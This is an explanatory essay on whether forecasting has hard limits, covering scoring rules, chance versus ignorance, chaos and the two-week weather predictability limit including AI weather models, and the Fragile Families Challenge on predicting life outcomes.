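# Are there hard ceilings on forecasting AI development and its social effects?

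## What would count as a hard ceiling on forecasting?

Forecasting means saying in advance what will happen, or how likely it is. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) may concern the technology itself, such as when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work, or its effects on jobs, science, politics or safety. A forecast can fail because the forecaster lacked data or skill. It can also fail because nothing knowable at the time determined the outcome, so a more skilled or better-informed forecaster would have done no better.

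A hard ceiling is a limit on forecast accuracy that no method, data or computing power could overcome. A practical ceiling is the best accuracy people can reach with the data and methods they have now. The two are hard to tell apart in a track record, because forecasts stop improving in both cases. Outcomes that are not settled in advance would impose a hard ceiling, but whether any exist is an old question. In 1814 the French scholar Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" to an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. Later writers nicknamed this imaginary intellect Laplace's demon.

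### Keeping score

Many forecasts are probabilities. A dry day does not refute a 70% chance of rain, so a forecaster can be judged only over many forecasts. One test is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. It should rain on about 70 of every 100 days that had a 70% forecast. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

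The Brier score also rewards forecasts that distinguish days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. If the true chance is 70%, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Forecasting either 90% or 50% instead would raise the expected score to 0.25. Any departure from the true probability makes the expected score worse, which is why statisticians call the Brier score "strictly proper". *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) describes Murphy's 1973 decomposition, which starts with the score for always stating the long-run average, adds a penalty for poor calibration, and subtracts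 a credit for forecasts that vary with the outcome.

For quantities such as incomes or test marks, the usual measure is R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for. Suppose four students score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on an exam. Guessing the average, 65, for all of them gives squared errors that add up to 500. Predicting 55, 60, 65 and 80 gives squared errors that add up to 50, so R-squared is 1 − 50/500 = 0.9. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

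### The ceiling for an information set

Write Y for the outcome and X for the information set, meaning everything the forecaster knows when making the forecast. Cases with the same X look identical to the forecaster, who has to give them all the same forecast. Their outcomes may still differ, and no clever handling of X removes that spread. The highest R-squared that anyone can reach with X is therefore

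R²max = 1 − E[Var(Y | X)] / Var(Y)

Here Var(Y) is the variance of all outcomes, Var(Y | X) is the variance among cases that share the same X, and E is the average over all values of X. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) reached the same ratio from an idealised model of success in which "skill" covers every stable trait of a product or person and "luck" covers the rest. The ceiling is close to 1 if equally skilled cases have nearly the same outcome, and close to 0 if their outcomes vary almost as much as outcomes in general.

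The best achievable score depends heavily on X, the information the forecaster has. Suppose an event happens in 70% of cases and a forecaster knows only that. The best forecast is 70% every time, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. Now suppose a hidden fact splits the cases evenly into one half where the chance is 90% and another where it is 50%. The expected scores in the two halves are 0.09 and 0.25, so a forecaster who learns the fact averages 0.17. If the forecaster also learns a fact that determines the outcome of every 50% case, the average falls to 0.045.

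| What the forecaster knows | Best forecasts | Expected Brier score | Highest possible R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run average only | 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| The fact that splits the cases in half | 90% or 50% | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Also the fact that settles the 50% cases | 90%, 100% or 0% | 0.045 | 0.79 |

The score of 0.21 was a ceiling for that information set, but the error came from missing information. The forecaster could not have seen this in the record, because the forecasts in every row of the table are perfectly calibrated. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a forecaster has used everything there was to know.

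Holzmann and Eulert (2014) proved in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that more information never worsens the expected score of an ideal forecast, and improves it unless the forecast stays the same. This result covers only ideal forecasts. A real forecaster with few past cases may do worse after adding variables, by mistaking coincidences for patterns.

The date of the information matters too. Martin and colleagues distinguish forecasts made before a process starts from "peeking", which uses information from after it has started. Someone who predicts a film's total earnings after its opening weekend has far more information than someone who predicts them from the script, so an accurate forecast made after the opening weekend does not show that hits are predictable in advance.

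### Chance and ignorance

Forecasters commonly divide error into two parts. Aleatoric error comes from chance in the process being forecast and would remain even with complete knowledge. Epistemic error comes from missing data, poor measurement or a wrong model, and forecasters could in principle remove it.

The line between chance and ignorance is harder to draw than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a person who knew a coin's exact physical state could call the toss with better than even odds, so part of what most people would call chance is ignorance. It argues that the distinction is clear only within a given model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) goes further, reporting that machine-learning researchers use each of the terms "aleatoric"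 (chance) and "epistemic" (ignorance) for several different mathematical quantities. It proposes starting instead from a particular decision and asking how much new data would reduce its expected loss.

More data does not always reduce epistemic error, although epistemic error is often defined as the error that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with an example that can be restated with coins. A forecaster may watch as many tosses of a fair coin as he likes, and must then predict a second coin that has either two heads or two tails. His error comes entirely from ignorance, yet watching the fair coin will never reduce it, while seeing one toss of the second coin would eliminate it. Whether more data helps therefore depends on which data the forecaster can collect.

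*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. Some teams worked with government registers covering about four million people in the training data. Others had a survey of roughly a thousand people, which included a question about whether and when they intended to have children, information the registers lacked. Beyond about 100,000 people, extra register records brought almost no improvement. When the organisers tested the best model from each source on the same people, the register-based model had the larger squared error. Retraining two of the survey models without the question on intentions made them substantially worse.

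### Can anyone know that a ceiling has been reached?

Yan and Rahal (2025) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that nobody can know where the limits to prediction lie. They divide prediction error into four sources: badly measured predictors, a badly measured outcome, a wrong model, and chance. In a forecast of how well next year's AI systems will do on a test, for example, the predictors may be badly measured because developers keep the size of their training runs secret, and the outcome may be badly measured because the answer key contains mistakes. The model may be wrong because the forecaster drew a straight line where the true curve bends. Chance is the error that would remain if all three problems were fixed.

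The first three parts are epistemic and shrink as research advances, but nobody observes the fourth part separately. Researchers see only the total error, and cannot say how much of it would disappear with a predictor that no one has yet thought of measuring. Yan and Rahal therefore hold that it is impossible to know whether forecasters are close to the ceiling, and that statements about what is "predictable" should always name the information they are based on. They object to calling leftover error irreducible. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, do use the word, but they mean error that only a change of task, such as new predictors, could reduce. With this definition, they make no claim about what future data might achieve, so the dispute is partly about vocabulary.

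The argument succeeds as a warning against inferring a hard ceiling from poor results, and it applies to the forecaster stuck at 0.21 in the worked example. But if nobody can observe the share of error that is due to chance, then nobody can know that the share is small, or that enough data will make everything predictable. Yan and Rahal write that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future". This is possible, but their reasoning gives no grounds for expecting it. Past improvement doesn't help much either, since it shows that some error was removable but not how much of the remaining error is.

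The argument also goes too far if it rules out every estimate of a ceiling. Any score already achieved is a lower bound on the ceiling. Where researchers understand the process that produces the outcome, they can also work out an upper bound. Sivak and colleagues, including Yan and Rahal, did this for births. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership status, intentions and luck determined who had a child. Luck affected when a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. They then fitted a model to the simulated births. Even with the right variables, the model could not predict the luck.

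The measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of actual births that a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen. For the survey, the simulated ceiling was 0.86 to 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception, and the best real model reached 0.76. For the registers, the ceiling was 0.88 to 0.96 and the best model reached 0.59.

These bounds depend on assumptions. The simulation treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as luck, but a medical test might reveal some of them, which would raise the ceiling. It also leaves out other chance events, such as a couple's separation or the loss of a job, and including them would lower the ceiling. Even so, the estimate is far more informative than a list of failed predictions, because it is based on knowledge of how births come about. A claim of a hard ceiling needs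 a similar account of the process, one that implies no obtainable information would improve the forecasts further.

### What could set a hard ceiling

Chance in the process being forecast is the obvious candidate for a hard ceiling, and the best case for it comes from physics. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for the results of many measurements. Colbeck and Renner (2010), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, argued that no further information could improve on those probabilities, provided that quantum theory is correct and experimenters can choose their measurements freely. Lin (2025), in *On possible extensions of quantum mechanics*, finds an unwarranted assumption in the proof and concludes that quantum theory is sure to be the best possible predictor only where it leaves an outcome either completely certain or completely uncertain. So even the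 strongest case for a ceiling set by chance depends on the premises of a theorem.

A system with no randomness can also be impossible to forecast beyond some point. In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow until they swamp the forecast, and every real measurement has some error. This is why meteorologists often give a limit of about two weeks for daily weather forecasts. With a dynamical limit like this, the aleatoric error is zero because complete knowledge would settle the outcome, but nobody can have that knowledge. A hard ceiling therefore depends on how much a forecaster could find out, which may be much less than everything about the system.

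Logical limits on forecasting would remain even with complete knowledge. Some mathematical questions cannot be answered by any procedure, and physicists have designed theoretical systems whose future can be predicted only by answering such a question. Quanta Magazine's *'Next-Level' Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes these futures as unknowable even to an all-knowing demon. Forecasts also raise logical puzzles when they change what they predict or concern discoveries nobody has made yet.

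The other limits are practical. In *Limits to prediction*, notes for a course at Princeton University, Salganik and Narayanan (2024) list inputs that nobody records, relationships that change between the past and the future, and the "8 billion problem", which is that there are only so many people to learn from. They do not expect better data or algorithms to overcome these obstacles fully, so a practical limit can be permanent. For instance, there is only one history of AI, and more funding cannot produce a second one to compare it with. They also report that they had hoped to quantify irreducible error in an earlier edition of the course but did not succeed.

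### One field, many ceilings

Forecasting ceilings can differ between questions in the same field, so asking whether "society" or "technology" is predictable is too broad. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* (2026) applied the same methods to hundreds of questions about the same families. The median R-squared was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the models did no better than predicting the average, but some outcomes were much more predictable than others. Comparing whole fields is even less sound. Salganik and Narayanan observe that if book sales turned out to be easier to predict than film revenues, the reason might be only that publishers and studios collect different data before a launch.

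The ceiling also depends on the horizon, or how far ahead the forecast looks. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) gives the example of a quantity that drifts back towards its average while random shocks push it about. If each value keeps 95% of the previous deviation from the average, the highest possible R-squared is 0.90 one step ahead, 0.36 ten steps ahead and 0.05 thirty steps ahead. Accuracy falls smoothly towards the predictability limit, the horizon beyond which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. A forecast can also fail at one horizon and do better at a longer one. In Catt's second example, a monthly series with a yearly rhythm, a forecast from the current value alone can reach an R-squared of about 0.24 one month ahead, almost zero at six months and about 0.62 at twelve.

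The ceiling can also depend on how detailed the forecast is. Nobody can reliably predict a single toss of a fair coin, but the share of heads in 10,000 tosses will fall between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. Describing a system only by its large or average features, which scientists call coarse-graining, can turn a hopeless question into an easy one. It works for coins because the tosses are independent, so chance differences tend to cancel out. When one event influences all the others, or small early differences grow, the average can be as hard to predict as the individual events. Whether any AI system will pass a certain test by 2030 is a coarser question than which company's system will pass it first and in which month, and the two questions can have very different ceilings.

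## Does chaos set a fixed limit, as it is said to do for the weather?

The atmosphere follows known physical laws, yet nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon two months from now. The usual explanation is chaos, the growth of tiny measurement errors, but chaos alone doesn't set a fixed limit, because more accurate initial measurements always allow a longer forecast. The claim that daily weather forecasts can never reach much past two weeks needs a stronger argument, and meteorologists were still debating it in late 2026.

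### What chaos costs a forecaster

Until the nineteenth century, as Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty* recounts, physicists assumed that approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future. In a chaotic system this holds only for a while. If δ is the error in the starting measurements, the error after t days is about δ × e^(λt), where λ is the rate at which errors grow, known as the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error its user can tolerate. Solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

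T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If the error starts at 1% of its maximum and the forecast becomes worthless at 100%, the error has to grow a hundredfold. That takes 6.6 doublings, or about 13 days. Instruments ten times as accurate would reduce the starting error to 0.1% and add 3.3 doublings, or a little under 7 days. Each further tenfold improvement would add the same amount. A forecaster could therefore reach any horizon in principle, but the starting error would have to shrink exponentially as the horizon grows. A 60-day forecast would need a starting error of about one part in a billion.

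The growth rate is also only an average. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024), Palmer explains that some states of the atmosphere are much more predictable than others. To find out which kind they face, meteorologists typically run about 50 forecasts from almost identical starting states. If the forecasts stay close together, the atmosphere is in a predictable state.

### Lorenz's finite limit

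The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made chaos famous with a 1963 model of three equations. In that model, a small enough starting error allows a forecast of any length. But in 1969 Lorenz proposed that in fluids with many sizes of motion, two almost identical states would become completely different within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

The argument depends on errors growing faster at smaller scales. Errors in the position and strength of a storm system a thousand kilometres across double in about three days. Errors in the clouds within it double faster, and errors in the smaller eddies within the clouds double faster still. An error too small for any instrument to detect soon spoils the forecast of an eddy, then spreads to the cloud and finally to the storm.

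Palmer illustrates the consequence with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives useful forecasts for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model represent smaller motions, but if errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of 7 days. The next halving adds a quarter of 7 days, and so on:

7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

After ten halvings the total is 13.99 days, and no number of further halvings takes it past 14. If every halving added a full 7 days instead, the sum would grow without limit. Lorenz's conclusion therefore depends on whether errors grow faster at smaller scales. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) says this depends on how the wind's energy is divided between large and small motions. Forecasts may have no fixed limit if energy falls off very steeply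 towards small sizes, but the limit is finite if it falls off more gently, as it appears to do for motions smaller than the main storm systems.

Lorenz's own model was a simplification. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the main objection to it is that it combines equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy pattern that does not fit them at the scale of large weather systems. The limit is also not a theorem. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether it follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and linked the question to a famous unsolved problem about whether their solutions always stay smooth. Mathematicians working with AI have since proved that solutions can break down, as Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. But a breakdown in specially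 constructed flows does not show how errors spread in ordinary weather, so Lorenz's claim still depends on simulations.

### Where the two weeks come from

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Extrapolating from that rate gave a limit of about two weeks. Lorenz's 1969 model produced a similar number by a different method, but Lorenz later acknowledged that it left out processes that matter for real storms. Lorenz wrote more loosely of "an absolute limit of a few weeks" in *Climatic Predictability* (1975).

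Meteorologists estimate the limit by running a model from two or more similar starting states and treating the difference between the runs as the error, a method that Lorenz (1982) called common practice. Zhang and colleagues did this with the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They ran sets of ten forecasts from six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one version, the starting states differed by as much as the uncertainty left by real measurements, and in the other by a tenth as much.

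To decide when a forecast stops being useful, they compared forecast and observed departures from normal conditions, using the common cut-off of a correlation of 0.6. With realistic starting errors, forecasts were useful for about 10 days. With errors a tenth as large, they lasted 13 to 15 days. The growth of the errors closely matched this equation:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum. The term aε is ordinary chaotic growth, in which larger errors grow by larger amounts, and (1 − ε) slows the growth as the error approaches its maximum. The constant b is the error that small motions, such as those in storm clouds, keep adding however accurate the initial measurements are. Better measurements can always extend the forecast if b is zero, but when b is above zero, the horizon is finite even with perfect initial measurements.

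The table shows how many days the error takes to reach half its maximum, using illustrative values of a = 0.35 per day and b = 0 or 0.01 per day.

| Starting error | Chaos only (b = 0) | With error from small scales (b = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.1 days | 9.2 days |
| 0.1% | 19.7 days | 9.9 days |
| 0.01% | 26.3 days | 10.0 days |
| None | No limit | 10.0 days |

Zhang and colleagues used their fitted equation to estimate that shrinking the starting error much further would extend the forecast by perhaps only hours. This is an extrapolation, because they didn't run forecasts with errors that small. They checked their main result in a second, more detailed model but had the resources for only one pair of runs, and they warned that errors might grow at a different speed in future models.

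The limit also depends on the size of what is being forecast, and the two-week figure applies only to large patterns of air pressure. In the same simulations, the limit was under 3 days for features smaller than 200 kilometres and under 10 days for those smaller than 1,000 kilometres. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) gives a limit of one to three days for the intensity of a mature tropical cyclone and one to two days for local rainfall.

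Present weather forecasts haven't reached this proposed hard limit. In *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, Craig and Selz put the limit at 13 days and estimate that even a perfect model would reach only 8.5 days with today's starting errors. They estimate that those errors would have to fall to about a tenth of their present size before forecasts reached the limit. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly found that errors in large-scale patterns, rather than errors spreading up from tiny motions, may often limit regional forecasts.

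### AI forecasts that lasted a month

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast was trained on decades of past weather and forecasts six hours at a time, using each forecast to make the next. They asked whether any starting state would have led GraphCast to predict the following weeks correctly.

They started from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They ran a forecast, compared it with what had happened, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted those numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, beginning with two-day forecasts and gradually lengthening them.

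Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. Tuning the starting states over 14 days cut the average error at day ten by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they tuned over 32 days, and the resulting forecasts were useful, by the 0.6 standard, for 27.5 days. Some measurable skill lasted until day 33. The adjustments were typically no larger than the ordinary uncertainty in measurements of the atmosphere.

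If small-scale errors always ruin a forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have worked this well. Vonich and Hakim concluded that large weather patterns are probably predictable for at least a month, and that errors in small motions may have little effect on them.

The obvious objection is that the tuning used the known outcome. No forecaster knows next month's weather, so this was an extreme form of what Martin and colleagues call peeking. GraphCast is itself chaotic, with small differences doubling in about a day, so tiny adjustments to the starting state can lead to very different forecasts. Someone who already knows the outcome can choose the adjustments that lead to it. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have shown only that such starting states exist, and that finding them in real time remains an open problem.

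It is also unclear whether the adjustments made the starting states more accurate or compensated for faults in GraphCast. To test this, Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted states into Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, because more accurate starting states should help any good model. Pangu-Weather's error did fall, but the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%, and some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the gap may have come from the transfer itself, since Pangu-Weather uses a finer grid and could take in only part of the adjusted information.

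In a November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, the same researchers also tried leaving the starting state alone and adjusting GraphCast's internal settings to fit the known weather. Over 36 dates, this reduced the error across ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. The fit to past weather therefore could not show whether the original errors came from the measurements or from the model.

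They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Without this rule, the adjusted starting states cut the error in GraphCast's pressure-pattern forecasts by 79% and in Pangu-Weather's by 14%. With the rule, the reductions were 31% and 21%. Much of GraphCast's original gain therefore came from changes that did not improve Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Even the changes that helped both may reflect faults the two models share, since both were trained on ERA5.

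When the researchers adjusted GraphCast's settings separately for each day of the forecast, the error fell by 87%. A model with enough adjustable settings can closely match weather that has already happened, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. Vonich and Hakim write that this makes them less certain that their month-long forecasts revealed a limit beyond two weeks. Those forecasts are still a reason to test the two-week figure, but they do not show that anyone can forecast daily weather a month ahead.

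### The missing butterfly effect

Another reason for caution is that AI weather models may not reproduce the error growth on which Lorenz's limit depends. Meteorologists often call this growth the butterfly effect, a name also used for chaos in general. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI models against ICON, a physics-based model. For one date in June 2021, they ran each model from five starting states whose differences were only a thousandth as large as present measurement errors.

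In the most detailed version of ICON, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. None of the AI models reproduced this growth in a physically realistic way. Some showed no rapid growth. In others, the growth came from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, and in two of these models it vanished when the researchers used a different type of processor.

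The models also differed on whether there was a limit. As Selz and Craig made the starting differences smaller, ICON's predictability levelled off at 12 to 13 days, while the AI models without rapid growth kept gaining time at a steady rate, as if b in the equation above were zero. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more on this question. They suspect that the AI models lack rapid growth because every past weather state in the training data contains full-sized measurement errors, so the data contain no examples of what a tiny error does. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that the AI models may lack this growth because it has little influence on large weather patterns.

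*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific cause. AI weather models are trained on coarse data, which leave out small motions and record the atmosphere only every few hours. The researchers tested whether this matters in a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables, standing for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, standing for small motions. They trained 12 AI models of identical design on records of the system that varied in detail. The models trained on coarse records forecast the slow variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Those trained on complete records showed something much like the butterfly effect, and their forecast errors were about seven times as large.

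The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version showed rapid error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that models trained on coarse data learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without reproducing the rapid growth of errors in the small motions.

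Their backward forecasts support the same conclusion. They trained an AI model to reconstruct earlier weather from later weather, and it was useful up to 6.5 days into the past. Running the equations of a system like the atmosphere backwards fails almost at once because tiny errors grow rapidly, so the AI model had evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

This explains how AI models can be accurate without disproving the limit. Leaving out small motions removes their errors from the calculation, but the real motions still change the paths of storms. A model that includes only their average effect can't predict which way they will push a storm next week. In ordinary forecasts, made without hindsight, Pangu-Weather's 9.3 days is close to the 10 days that Zhang and colleagues gave for physics-based forecasts.

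On balance, the evidence favours a finite limit on forecasting daily weather, but it doesn't show exactly where that limit is. Vonich and Hakim cite physics-based simulations in which errors levelled off only after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. All of these figures come from models, and nobody has yet had measurements good enough to test them with real forecasts.

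### Why climate can be predictable when weather is not

Nobody can forecast the temperature in Chicago on a given day next January, but we can safely predict that January will be colder than July. The Earth's tilt determines the difference between the seasons, so errors in today's measurements don't affect that prediction. A weather forecast depends on the exact present state of the atmosphere, while climate, the range and average of the weather over many years, depends mainly on conditions such as sunlight, ocean temperatures and greenhouse gases.

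Averaging also helps. Suppose the temperature on July afternoons in some town typically varies by 4 degrees around its average. Weather comes in spells, and a month might contain about six independent ones, so the monthly average would vary by 4/√6, or about 1.6 degrees. The average of ten Julys would vary by only about 0.5 degrees. Warming of 2 degrees would be hard to notice on any one afternoon but obvious in the ten-year average.

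However, Lorenz warned that averages are not automatically predictable. If the weather never repeats itself exactly, its averages don't either, and climate forecasts also get worse the further ahead they extend. They are possible because some parts of the system change slowly. Sea surface temperature, for example, can influence the weather for months. Lorenz also described systems with more than one possible lasting climate, where chance may determine which one prevails.

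Lorenz distinguished forecasts of what the climate will be from estimates of what it would be under a stated condition. Scientists can use atmospheric physics to estimate how the climate would change if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. To forecast the climate for a particular date, they must also predict whether and when carbon dioxide will double, which they can't work out from the physics because it depends on human decisions.

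### Does the argument apply to AI?

Meteorologists can estimate a limit because they have equations for the atmosphere, which they can run twice from almost the same start to measure how quickly the results diverge. Nobody has comparable equations for how AI laboratories, chips, budgets, ideas and laws change over time. Without them, and with only one history of AI to observe, no one has measured λ for AI progress, so no one can use the formula for T to calculate a horizon. Someone who says that chaos makes AI unpredictable beyond five years is applying a conclusion from weather science without the measurements that support it there.

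It isn't clear that small differences grow. Suppose an accident delays one laboratory's discovery of a new training method by six months. If three rivals are close to the same discovery, the accident may hardly change when the method comes into use, and its effect on the technology will fade. But it might change which company attracts the most customers and investment, and that difference could keep growing. The accident would then matter much more for a forecast of which company will lead than for a forecast of the technology.

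Lorenz's finite limit is even harder to apply to AI development. It requires errors to spread from small scales to large ones, as from eddies to clouds to storms, with each smaller scale adding less time to the forecast than the one above it. These additions must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Nobody has shown that disturbances spread in this way from researchers to companies to countries, or measured how long each step takes.

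When a weather forecast loses its skill, forecasters can also fall back on the long-run average for the season, because the weather keeps returning to the same range. AI capabilities have moved far beyond their past range, so their historical average is a poor guide to the future. AI forecasters would have to compare predictions with something else, such as a continuing trend, whose errors may grow differently from those of a seasonal average.

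The GraphCast experiments show that a close fit to the past can prove little, and this lesson does carry over to AI. A model of AI progress with enough adjustable settings could match the last ten years almost perfectly and still forecast the next two badly. A fairer test would fix the settings and then compare the model's predictions with events that were not used to choose those settings.

Lorenz's distinction between a forecast and a what-if estimate is also useful for AI. An example of a what-if estimate is how well an AI system would perform if its developer used ten times as much computing power. A forecast of how well AI systems will perform in 2030 also requires predictions about investment, chip supply and government policy, so it can remain uncertain even when researchers can make the what-if estimate quite accurately.

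Even if a hard ceiling exists, forecasters may not have reached it. According to Zhang and colleagues, useful weather forecasts extended about 7 days ahead in the late 1980s and about 10 days thirty years later. Better observations, models and computers produced this gain, while the estimated limit stayed at about two weeks.

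## Why are individual lives so hard to predict?

Unlike meteorologists, sociologists have no equations from which to estimate a limit on prediction, but they can give many researchers the same records of people's early lives and see how well anyone predicts what came later. The best-known such test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

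### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Challenge drew on a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed parents and teachers, visited homes, tested the children and, from age 9, interviewed them too. By 2020, more than 750 journal articles had used the data.

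In 2017 the researchers had collected the age-15 data but had not yet released them, so the organisers could run a contest on outcomes that no outsider had seen. Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9. For half of the families they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. Teams could check their progress on some of these families, but the organisers kept the outcomes for the rest hidden until the contest closed and used them for the final scores.

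Many of the 160 teams that submitted valid entries used machine learning. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that the best R-squared was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. With an R-squared of 0.19, the typical error in grade points was only 10% smaller than if the team had guessed the average for every child, because √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9.

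The organisers compared these results with a simple model that used four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this model, and many were worse.

Poor prediction extends beyond the six outcomes. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* covers 484 outcomes in the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median gain in R-squared over a single-variable model was 0.01. The most predictable outcomes included whether the child's parents were married to each other (R-squared of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Even for height, a model using only the child's sex and height at age 9 did about as well as the full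 procedure.

### Why the teams' agreement matters

The teams used many different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The teams also failed on the same families, such as those that had been evicted and those whose children had unusually high or low grades. If poor methods had caused the low scores, some other method should have done much better on some of these families.

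Part of the agreement is automatic, though. When the evidence is weak, a sensible forecaster stays close to the average for everyone, so weak forecasts resemble each other even if they use different clues. Suppose outcomes have a variance of 1. A well-calibrated forecast with an R-squared of 0.05 then has a variance of 0.05. The average squared difference between two such forecasts would be 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 if they were uncorrelated, while the average squared difference between each forecast and the truth would be 0.95.

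The better evidence is that Salganik and colleagues combined the entries and found no substantial improvement. Two unrelated forecasts, each with an R-squared of 0.05, could together reach 0.10, because each would contain information the other lacked. The teams had therefore probably extracted much the same information from the data.

The teams' agreement suggests that they were near the practical ceiling for this dataset, but it does not prove a hard ceiling. Every team had the same variables and training families, and another variable or a much larger sample might have raised the ceiling, as Yan and Rahal's argument implies. Salganik and colleagues claim only "practical limits" in some settings, and they expect predictability to vary with the outcome, horizon, data and social group.

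### What the data missed

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They chose many families in which the child's grades were far above or below what the Challenge's most accurate model had predicted. The person leading each interview did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, and so was less likely to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

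They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Here f(X) is the model's prediction for a person with record X, and E(Y | X) is the true average outcome among people with that record. The first part, irreducible error, arises because people with identical records have different outcomes. The second, learning error, arises because the model's prediction differs from the true average for those people.

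Suppose two children have identical records but grade averages of 2 and 4, and a model predicts 3.5 for both. Its squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. The best possible prediction, 3, would have an average squared error of 1, which is the irreducible error. The remaining 0.25 is learning error: the model's prediction was 0.5 too high, and 0.5 squared is 0.25.

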